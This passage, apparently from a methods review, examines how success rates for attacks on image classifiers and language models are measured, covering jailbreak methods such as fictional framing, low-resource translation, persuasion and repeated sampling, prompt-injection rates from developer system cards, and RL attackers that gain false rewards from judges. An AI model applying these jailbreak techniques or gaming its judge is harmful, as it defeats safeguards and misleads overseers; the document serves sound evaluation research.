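Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which developers attack a classifier while they train it and teach it to label the altered images correctly. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and an l∞ budget of 4/255, less than a third of the 0.05 that earlier papers often allowed. Every attack scored below 17% against the adversarially trained model, while all but two scored above 40% against the ordinary one.

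They illustrate the effect with Square Attack, whose reported success rate falls from 79.04% to 16.06%. The second number matches their result for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255. The source of the first is less clear, because they also report 79% for Square Attack with a budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries. If the 79.04% comes from that run, the drop reflects both adversarial training and the smaller budgets.

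Other attacks in the study have clearer pairs of results. ADMIX is a transfer attack, while BASES and TREMBA combine substitute models with queries to the target.

| Attack | Ordinary model, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | Ordinary model, 16/255 | Adversarially trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIX | 77.90% | 2.54% | 98.28% | 14.24% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 99.56% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 99.84% | 32.67% |

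Adversarial training cut all three success rates by more than 95% at the smaller budget. A target that nearly every attack defeats is a poor choice for ranking attacks because it can hide differences between them. At the larger budget, BASES and TREMBA had almost the same success rate on the ordinary model, but TREMBA succeeded more than twice as often on the adversarially trained one.

A good attack can also look weak because its target is hard to fool. Running a strong white-box attack on the same model is one way to check. Krone and colleagues did this for the adversarially trained classifier on which RIBA succeeded in 18 of 100 cases. PGD, a white-box attack that repeatedly follows the gradient, also succeeded in 18 cases when allowed 10,000 steps. RIBA's low rate probably comes from the target's resistance, although 100 images are too few to show that the two attacks are equally strong.

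Djilani and colleagues publish enough data for a similar check with AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks. Against their adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeds on 43.84% of images and Square Attack on 16.05%. Against Swin-L, a much larger model trained with both adversarial training and extensive data augmentation, the rates are 25.98% and 8.65%. Square Attack's rate falls by almost half from ResNet-50 to Swin-L, but as a share of AutoAttack's rate it falls only from 37% to 33%. Most of the drop therefore reflects Swin-L being harder for both attacks to fool.

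The success rate of an attack that uses substitute models depends on both the substitutes and the target. With ordinary substitutes, BASES succeeded on 81.08% of images against the ordinary ResNet-50 but only 1.26% against Swin-L. With adversarially trained substitutes, it succeeded on 17.94% against ResNet-50 and 12.55% against Swin-L. Neither set of substitutes was better against both targets, so a single success rate for BASES is hard to interpret unless the paper names the substitutes as well as the target.

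### Thirty jailbreaks on ten language models

Success rates vary at least as much between targets when the targets are language models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used software agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working code, with success rates close to the published ones on average. They then ran each jailbreak against ten models, always using AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and the same GPT-4o judge and criteria.

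On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the jailbreak. The average success rate on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was only 9.13%, but one jailbreak succeeded in 82% of cases. If the average weights all 30 jailbreaks equally, the other 29 averaged about 6.6%.

This average depends on which jailbreaks the researchers include. Adding ten weak ones would make the model look safer, although the model hadn't changed. An attacker who can choose the method would care about the 82%, while the 9.13% is the expected success rate for someone who picks one of these 30 at random. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore give more weight to the highest rate. The average is more useful for finding out whether a weakness is specific to one method or common to many.

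Fixing the dataset and the judge removes two major causes of disagreement between papers, but each jailbreak kept the settings from its own paper. Some produce a single prompt, while others generate many candidates and keep the best, or revise the prompt based on the target's replies. When two jailbreaks have different success rates on GPT-5.1, the higher-scoring one may use a better method or may have had more attempts. Comparing one jailbreak across the ten models is fairer because its settings stay the same.

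Even that comparison may favour some models. When a paper reported several configurations, Fang and colleagues reproduced the one for the most recent GPT model. Those settings may work less well on Claude or Llama, so a low success rate on those models could mean that they resist the jailbreak or that nobody adjusted it for them. Retuning every jailbreak for every model would instead measure how well an attacker can do with effort, but it would take far more work.

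### Prompts that were never refused

A success rate on a language model also depends on whether the test prompts ask for anything the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that succeeded 31% to 52% of the time without any modification. These successes are counted even though the jailbreak didn't cause them, like images that a classifier gets wrong before an attack.

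The conversion formula for images gives a rough correction. If b is the success rate of the unmodified prompts and R the rate with the jailbreak, the share of previously refused prompts that the jailbreak unlocked is

(R − b) / (1 − b).

For a reported rate of 60%, this gives 42% if b is 31%, but only 17% if b is 52%. The same reported rate can therefore mean that a jailbreak is fairly strong on one model and weak on another. The formula assumes that every prompt that worked unmodified still works with the jailbreak. Some may not, because a jailbreak can confuse the model or make a harmless question look suspicious. Recording each prompt's result with and without the jailbreak would avoid the assumption.

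A high baseline might mean that the model is unsafe or that the prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten prompts in one category was clearly against policy. A jailbreak that got answers to the other nine and a refusal for that one would have a 90% success rate in the category, without obtaining anything clearly against policy.

Prompts like these can also reverse a comparison between models. An attack would have a 90% success rate against a model that answers the nine acceptable prompts and refuses the harmful one, and a rate of zero against a model that refuses all ten. The first model would look less safe even though it made no clear mistake, while the second refused nine people it could probably have helped.

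## How do repeated attempts and automated judges change success rates on language models?

A language model generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a request the first time and comply the second. Attackers can exploit this by repeating the request. Many researchers count a request as a success if any of K responses succeeds, a rule called best-of-K. Extra attempts raise the success rate of almost any attack, and they also give the automated judge more chances to make a mistake.

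### From one response to 392

Suppose each response to a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. Therefore

P(at least one success in K responses) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If p is 1%, the probability is 63% after 100 responses and 98% after 392, although the attack itself hasn't improved.

The number 392 comes from a comparison published by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023). They attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with a method they call Generation Exploitation. They reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box search for text to append to a request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

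Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each success rate was calculated. Generation Exploitation sends the unchanged request under 49 combinations of sampling settings and collects eight responses for each, or 392 in total. A scoring model picks the most promising response, and the judge evaluates only that one. GCG improves its added text over 500 steps, but its rate was based on only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG a best-of-392 score, using 392 of the 500 versions of the text it produces along the way.

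If every request were equally easy, a success probability of only 0.56% per response would produce an 89% success rate after 392 responses. The real probabilities were higher on average and varied widely between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the method on the same model with 100 requests, and a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings. That is lower than GCG's 31%, although the two rates come from separate experiments.

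They also found that the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, while the single-response rate stayed almost flat except at the highest temperatures. To see how this can happen, suppose a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the rest. Its single-response rate and its best-of-49 rate are both 20%. If it instead has a 20% chance of complying with each request, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. A higher temperature moves a model from the first pattern towards the second, because fewer requests have no chance of succeeding. On the smaller 7B version of the model, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature.

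### Asking again as a baseline

A jailbreak scored on the best of K attempts should have to beat sending the original request K times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request. For their baseline, they sent each of the 160 unmodified requests described earlier once, and 31% succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat.

When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts each, the success rate rose to 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original comparison reached 0.88 on this model, and most were below 0.6. The gap between 0.83 and 0.6 is hard to interpret because the two groups used different judges, Chouldechova and colleagues set the temperature to a very high 2.0, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. But because the original study gave its baseline only one attempt, it could not show how much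 of any jailbreak's success came from the jailbreak and how much from the 49 extra attempts.

Changing the number of attempts can also change which jailbreak looks better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepInception and the rewriting method with 50 requests on Vicuna-7B, another small open-weight model. DeepInception places the request inside a fictional story, and the rewriting method rephrases it repeatedly.

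| Method | Original rules | Success | Revised rules | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 percentage points under the original rules and trailed by 50 under the revised ones. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the revision reduced both the number of responses and the number of starting points for rewriting, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The formula for repeated attempts gives a rough estimate of the effect of starting points. If one search succeeds 16% of the time, at least one of five independent searches would succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.84⁵), close to the 64% observed with 50 requests. Starting over five times could therefore explain most of rewriting's original lead.

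For DeepInception, the formula predicts 85% after five responses, well above the observed 66%. Some requests are probably much harder than others, and repeating the hard ones helps little. Even under the revised rules, the methods don't use the same number of model calls, because rewriting needs extra calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals.

### How developers report attempts

In 2026, some developers publish success rates by number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message so that a model reading it will follow them. A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer releases with a model.

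Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts on one benchmark. For Opus 5, it was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 3.1% and 20.0%. An attack on Sol was therefore about 15 times as likely to succeed as one on Opus 5 after one attempt, and ten times as likely after 15.

Older Claude models had much higher rates in other tests. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, reports that attacks on a version operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded within 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test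 by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% of the time after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

All of these rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts from the first attempt:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
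| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula fails here because it applies the average success probability to every test case. In one test of Opus 5 operating a computer, an attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in a single scenario. If every scenario had that success probability, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14. Reliably calculating a best-of-200 rate from a single-attempt rate, or the reverse, requires knowing how the successes are distributed across scenarios.

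Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These measures can rank models differently. In coding tests with an extra safeguard switched on, the attacker succeeded on 0.09% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking and 0.18% against Opus 5. But it succeeded at least once in 5 of 40 scenarios for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Opus 5, though a difference of one scenario could easily be chance. For Claude Mythos 5, the same safeguard lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11.

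The share of attempts is more relevant to a company facing many attackers who each try once, while the share of scenarios describes one attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic considers the second case generous to the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In its coding tests, however, the developers tuned Shade, an attack tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice, against earlier models before applying it to the new ones. A newer model may look safer partly because the attacks were tuned to its predecessors.

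Comparisons between developers are harder still. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives one robustness score, 0.963, where higher is better. Subtracting it from 1 leaves 3.7%, but this isn't directly comparable to the 31.5% that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.8 in a browser, because OpenAI tested known attacks on one type of system, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model across 129 environments. According to the same article, Google and Meta give no such rate in their cards. The 31.5% is also a share of attempts, and the same attacker succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 environments, or 63%.

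The label on a success rate doesn't always make clear which quantity the developer measured. On a page about defences against prompt injection, Anthropic gives a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 under a "Best-of-N" attacker with 100 attempts per environment. This is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one of the 100 attempts did.

### What the judge adds and removes

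A judge can count a failed response as a success or miss a real one. Let α be the probability that a response really meets the success criterion. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per request, the expected attack success rate is the sum of the two contributions:

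E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to construct two equally vulnerable systems that look different. Both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected success rates are 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| System | Real success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
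|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The judge makes the same number of errors on both systems, but it misses more successes on A and counts more failures as successes on B. Its overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which reports that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe way of responding that two judges often mistook for compliance. In the same paper, the choice of judge determined which of two other models looked safer. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

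*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges with human labels on two datasets. The five that rely on a general-purpose language model all used the same one, so differences between them came mainly from their instructions and procedures. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers, was the most accurate on both datasets. It was 92.3% accurate on one and 95.2% on the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

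Even the lower of these false positive rates matters when real successes are rare. The results on the first dataset imply a TPR of about 90%. If JADES made errors at the same rates on a target that really complied 2% of the time, the formula gives an expected reported success rate of about 7.5%, and three quarters of those reported successes would be false. The error rates might be lower on a target that refuses plainly, since clear refusals are easy to recognise.

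An overall success rate can also look right when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. The second dataset has 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successes. Mu reports that the judge from JailbreakBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successes were successful. The published scores imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes and added about 30 false ones. Its success rate would be 26%, close to the 22% from human labels, because most of the false successes offset successes it had missed.

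Both datasets are small and in English, and each comes from a paper that also introduced one of the six judges. JADES performed best on the dataset from its own paper, possibly because the judge and the dataset were built on similar ideas of what counts as success, but it also performed best on the other dataset. The human labels are imperfect too, since the three people who labelled each response in the first dataset sometimes disagreed.

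### One attack, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues applied three judging procedures to eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier assigns each response a risk score, with anything above 0.5 counting as a success. The third judge is Qwen3-30B, a larger language model that follows the published StrongREJECT criteria. It decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The published formula for the score is

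z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is how convincing the response is. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so a response that isn't a refusal needs ratings that add up to at least 7.

One of the attacks translates requests into languages for which models have little training data and translates the responses back into English. Its success rate over 150 combinations of request and model was 96.0% when measured by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the Qwen3 judge.

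Reading the responses explains much of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the classifier's procedure had selected, and 31 merely translated the request back into English. These translations contain no refusal and repeat the request's harmful wording, but they don't help the attacker. The low success rate is therefore much more plausible than the high one for this attack.

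For some attacks, the Qwen3 judge counted more successes than the classifier did. DeepInception's success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to Qwen3. For an attack based on persuasion, the rates were 6.7% and 52.7%. The classifier may miss harmful content inside a story, or Qwen3 may count detailed fiction as a success too readily. Without human labels for the individual responses, nobody can tell which judge made more errors.

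The procedures also differ in how they handle several responses to the same request. Keyword matching counts the request as a success if any response passes, the classifier judges only one response chosen by a separate scoring model, and Qwen3 scores every response and keeps the highest score. The three rates for the translation attack therefore depend on how responses are chosen as well as how they are judged.

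In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times without any jailbreak. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a common program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of the three judges had found any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rates were 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. An informal manual review found a rate of about 42%.

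Some of the responses that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request. Still, if the manual estimate is roughly right, the model gave a harmful answer to about 21 of 50 requests that it had refused when asked once. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They don't go further because more sampling could also produce more nonsense that a judge would wrongly count as a success.

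The evidence is too limited to say how large these effects are elsewhere. The study covers 50 requests and three small models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment to see how much the rates vary. They had not validated the Qwen3 judge against independent labels, and they say the code for rescaling its ratings still needs checking. The manual estimate is based on one author's subjective judgement. The 93-point gap between two judges is too large for these problems to explain, but the difference between 50% and 42% is only four requests.

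### More attempts, more false successes

Best-of-K scoring counts a request as broken if the judge marks any response as a success. Later responses therefore can't correct a false success, but if the judge misses a real one, it may still detect a success in a later response.

Suppose a model never complies with any request, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of its responses. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in 100 responses is

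1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

When a request is attempted many times, a small false positive rate in the judge can distort the reported success rate more than a large false negative rate. If a model refuses every request but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as successes, the reported success rate would be 63% after 100 responses per request and 98% after 392. If the model instead complies 5% of the time and the judge has no false positives, a perfect judge would find at least one success in 100 responses for 99.4% of requests. A judge that misses half of the successes would still find one for 92%.

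If each request gets 100 independent responses, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 failed responses, to keep false successes below 5% of requests. That is far below the 3.9% and 5.8% that Mu found for the best of six judges. A test with a few hundred labelled responses, like either of Mu's datasets, is too small to show that a judge is that accurate.

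Assuming independence makes these examples somewhat pessimistic. A judge is likely to err often on some requests and rarely on others. If all of its errors fell on one request in ten, at most 10% of requests could have a false success, however many responses the attacker collected. The actual rate of false successes lies between these extremes, and researchers have to measure it with the same number of responses and the same selection rule as the attack.

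Using one model to select a response and another to judge it does not necessarily solve the problem. In Generation Exploitation, the scoring model and the judge had the same type of training on different data from the same source. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the best-of-K rate was only modestly lower when this scoring model chose the response than when the judge did. If the two models make the same mistakes, the scoring model will select responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

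Requiring several judges to agree can reduce false positives if their errors differ. Three judges with independent false positive rates of 5% would all label a failed attempt a success about once in 8,000 times. But if each independently detects 90% of real successes, all three will agree on only 73% of them. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks that extend over a conversation, applied such a rule to published attacks. Success rates fell most for the attacks that originally used more permissive judges, which suggests that part of their lead came from the judges.

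### When the judge also supplies the reward

Judge errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because a false success earns the same reward as a real one, and training reinforces whichever kind the attacker finds more often.

The softmax slope formula that explained why trained attackers repeat themselves also applies here. Suppose 5% of an untrained attacker's messages get responses that the judge wrongly accepts, 1% get real successes, and the rest earn nothing. With each kind of message treated as one action, the expected reward J is 0.06, so the slope is 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047 for the misleading messages and 0.0094 for the effective ones. Training therefore raises the score of the misleading messages five times as fast. The reported success rate rises, while the share of reported successes that are real falls from one in six.

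If real successes were more common at the start, training would favour them over false ones. The danger is therefore greatest with a well-defended target, where real successes are so rare that even an accurate judge produces more false successes than real ones. A judge's false positive rate on ordinary responses is also a poor guide to its rate on the responses a trained attacker obtains, because training has selected for responses that the judge marks as successes.

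Researchers often use the same judge to reward the attacker and to measure its success. Perez and colleagues and Tava did this in the red-teaming experiments described earlier, as did Beutel and colleagues for one of their baselines. That baseline's reward combined a length penalty with scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text. Beutel and colleagues then counted an attack as successful based on the same classifier, with a threshold of 0.5. A high success rate for this baseline would show that the attacker had learned to raise the classifier's score, but not necessarily that it had found more harmful behaviour. *Active Attacks* (2025) also uses a toxicity classifier as the reward.

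The most direct evidence of false rewards comes from a bank's study, *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026). Liu, Kemik and colleagues trained an attacker against financial-services guardrails, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker wrote 12 messages for each of four goals. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave each result a compliance score between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more successful attacks. The attacker's reward was 1 minus the compliance score, and a compliance score below 0.25 counted as a success.

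By searching the judge's written explanations, Liu and colleagues found 274 supposed successes that seemed to involve a different failure from the one the attacker had been asked to cause. One author checked each against its goal and the target's response, and none had achieved the goal. The judge had counted other undesirable behaviour as achieving the goal.

These cases show that a capable judge can give false rewards during training. They don't show how often this happens, because Liu and colleagues picked them for looking suspicious. Liu and colleagues also caution that the cases don't show that the attacker learned to exploit the errors. Stronger evidence would be a false positive rate that rises during training, measured by having people label responses from several stages. The argument for drift is sound in theory, but none of these experiments measures how large the drift is.

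The attacker can also earn a false reward by leaving out the difficult part of its task. In another of the bank's tests, it had to get a particular piece of personal information past a detector. A message that omits the information will pass, much as a damaged malware file may pass an antivirus program, so the training system gives no credit unless the information is present. It also gives no credit for an empty response or an unreadable verdict, so that technical faults aren't counted as successful attacks.

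Training a new judge to agree with the old one would not remove the old one's errors. Liu and colleagues trained a small model called Laya on the verdicts of Opus 4.8, which raised its agreement with Opus on new attacks from 52.7% to 92.3%, but some of that agreement could be copied mistakes. Another model, Jev, agreed with Opus only 80.3% of the time but rejected 223 (81%) of the 274 known false successes. General strictness doesn't fully explain this, because Jev rejected only about a third of all the successes Opus had credited.

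In *RL-ATTACK* (2026), the attacker trains against a safety classifier that reads only the prompt, and is rewarded for reducing the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A judge later assesses the target model's response to decide whether the attack succeeded. The attacker could get the training reward by making a request harmless, but the target's answer would then be harmless too, and an accurate judge would count a failure. The drawback is that the attacker may learn to fool the classifier without learning anything useful against the target.

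Using the same model in the attack and as the final judge doesn't always inflate the success rate. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the PAIR attack used Qwen3-30B to judge its attempts and Vicuna-13B to revise its prompts. Its average success rate was 21% under the final judge, which was also based on Qwen3-30B, and 46% under the classifier, which played no part in the search. PAIR made at most nine attempts per request and trained no policy, so it had far less opportunity to adapt to the judge than an agent that receives thousands of rewards.

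Some goals don't require a language-model judge. In its browser tests, Anthropic uses a program inside each environment to check whether the injected instruction had its intended effect. Such a program can also contain errors, but a person can inspect its rules, and fluent text alone won't satisfy it. This kind of check works for actions such as sending a file to the wrong address, but it can't determine whether a page of advice would really help someone cause harm, which is what most jailbreak studies need to measure.

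## How much of a reported rate comes from random seeds, tuning and weak baselines?

Randomness affects nearly every attack, but it makes some success rates less reliable than others. Square Attack chooses where to place its squares at random and independently for each image, so the effect on the success rate mostly averages out over thousands of images. A trained-policy attack uses the same policy on every test image, so a bad training run lowers the success rate across the whole test set, and testing on more images doesn't correct for it.

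The result of training can depend on the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The seed determines the starting weights of the agent's network and the actions it explores. Early actions determine which rewards the agent receives, and those rewards change the policy, which determines the next actions. So a small difference at the start can grow into a different policy at the end.

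This problem mostly doesn't affect RIBA, because RIBA starts a new agent for every image. Krone and colleagues tested it on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images, so their averages cover 9,498 separate agents. The problem fully affects Max Loss and Min Norm, as well as AutoAttacker, which carries its networks over from one image to the next.

### Evidence from games and simulated robots

Much of the concern about seeds goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson, Islam and colleagues. They trained an agent to control a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so this split may be more striking than most. A typical paper shows only one group of five, so readers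 can't tell whether that group was lucky. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what researchers might have reported. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. The median score across games remained uncertain with fewer than roughly 50 to 100 runs, and one algorithm was probably better than another with a higher published score.

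Game scores may vary more than success rates, which must fall between 0 and 100%, but Tava's red-teaming experiment gives some direct evidence from attacks. Its trained attacker succeeded on 58% to 81% of the 26 test requests, depending on the run. With so few requests, chance in the test alone gives each rate a standard error of about 9 points, so the policies from different runs may differ by less than this range suggests.

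### More seeds or more images

Two sources of error need separate treatment. Let s be the standard deviation of the success rate between seeds, m the number of seeds, p the average success rate and n the number of test images. Then

standard error = √( s²/m + p(1 − p)/n ).

The first term is the error from seeds and the second is the error from images. The formula assumes that researchers test every agent on the same n images.

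Suppose three agents succeed on 60% of 5,000 images on average, and the standard deviation between seeds is 5 percentage points. The seeds contribute 5/√3, or about 2.9 points, to the standard error of the average, and the images contribute √(0.6 × 0.4/5,000), or about 0.7 points, for a combined standard error of 2.97 points. Doubling the number of images reduces it only to 2.93. Testing 12 agents on 500 images each would reduce it to 2.6 and require 6,000 test attacks instead of 15,000. But the researchers would have to train four times as many agents, which usually takes far more computation than testing them.

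Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. With a known standard deviation of 5 points, seed error would give a 95% interval of about ±6 points. Estimating the same 5 points from the three agents would widen the standard t-interval to about ±12 points.

Bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by resampling their results, can understate this uncertainty. With three success rates from one target model, the usual bootstrap interval for their average can't extend below the lowest rate or above the highest. If rates are spread symmetrically around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it one time in four (2 × ½³), so a nominal 95% interval contains the true average at most 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow, even with results from 26 games.

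Reporting only the best seed adds an upward bias to the random error. If success rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three seeds is on average 4.2 points above the true mean, and the best of ten is 7.7 points above it. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can introduce this bias unknowingly when they choose which seeds to report. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, "A single lucky seed is not evidence." Publishing the chosen seed does not remove the bias, but it lets others repeat the run, or nearly so, since some graphics-processor operations vary even with a fixed seed.

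Domico and colleagues trained three agents for each setting and plotted 95% intervals during training, but their comparison with Square Attack on new images gives one rate per attack and no interval. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, Max Loss leads Square Attack by six points, 59% to 53%. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points and the 59% were an average of three agents, the standard error of that lead would be about 3 points. If the 59% came from one agent, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the lead could easily be luck. The 12-point lead against VGG-16 on SVHN would be less likely to be luck in either case. Publishing each agent's success rate would show the actual spread between seeds.

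### Eleven pitfalls in security research

McFadden and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this kind in deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. Their searches in April and December 2025 found 1,603 papers. They kept the 363 that came from leading venues or had more than ten citations a year, then narrowed these to the 66 that mainly apply deep reinforcement learning to a security problem. They listed 11 pitfalls based on a pilot review of 37 papers. Two reviewers then checked each of the 66 papers for every pitfall and agreed in 81.5% of cases. They discussed the rest and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

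| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers, fully | Papers, partly | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy convergence | No evidence that training had settled before it stopped | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Hyperparameter reporting | Settings missing | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Variance analysis | No study of differences between training runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Partial observability | Agent lacks information that the method assumes it has | 20 | 20 | 61% |
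| MDP specification | State, action, reward or transitions unclear | 4 | 35 | 59% |
| Non-stationarity | Changes in the real environment ignored | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Gain attribution | Policy credited with gains from its actions or information | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Application motivation | No good reason for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Environment complexity | Test environment too simple | 12 | 15 | 41% |
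| Modelling correctness | Decision process doesn't match the task | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Underlying assumptions | Requirements unrealistic in practice | 10 | 9 | 29% |

McFadden and colleagues report an average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper, including partial cases. The average is about three if only full cases are counted. Only 15 of the 66 papers are about creating adversarial inputs, so the averages for attack papers alone could differ.

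The pitfalls that most directly affect an attack's success rate are missing variance analysis, unreported hyperparameters, training that stops before convergence, and poor gain attribution. Without variance analysis, readers don't know how much the rate varies across seeds. Missing hyperparameters make it hard to rerun the attack or to tell how much effort went into tuning it. If training stopped early, the success rate may depend more on the stopping point than on the method. When gain attribution is poor, the policy gets credit for successes that random actions might also have achieved. Some other pitfalls affect what a rate means in practice, such as assuming unlimited queries. A poor reason for choosing reinforcement learning doesn't make the success rate wrong.

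Convergence can be hard to judge even when a paper shows the learning curve. Domico and colleagues reduce the learning rate steadily to zero during training, which makes any policy stop changing by the end, so a flat curve would not prove that the agent had nothing left to learn.

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. One of their case studies suggests that five can be far too few. An agent that searches web applications for security holes found 75.2% of them on average over 20 runs, with a 95% interval from 59.4% to 90.9%. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points between runs, so a t-interval from five runs with the same spread would extend more than 40 points in each direction.

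The case study compared this agent with one whose states no longer combined different situations. The second agent found 85.3%, with an interval from 76.7% to 94.0%, and McFadden and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. But judging by the published intervals, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −8 to +28 points, so 20 runs don't establish that the correction helped, although it makes sense in theory.

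### Who got the tuning

In an extreme example from Henderson and colleagues, using a larger policy network cut one algorithm's average return by 98%. They trained PPO and its predecessor TRPO to control a simulated hopping robot, with five runs for each configuration. With a small network, the average returns were 2,790 for PPO and 2,674 for TRPO. With a larger network, TRPO scored 2,980 and PPO only 61. Someone who chose the larger network because it suited TRPO and used it for both algorithms would have concluded that PPO could hardly learn the task.

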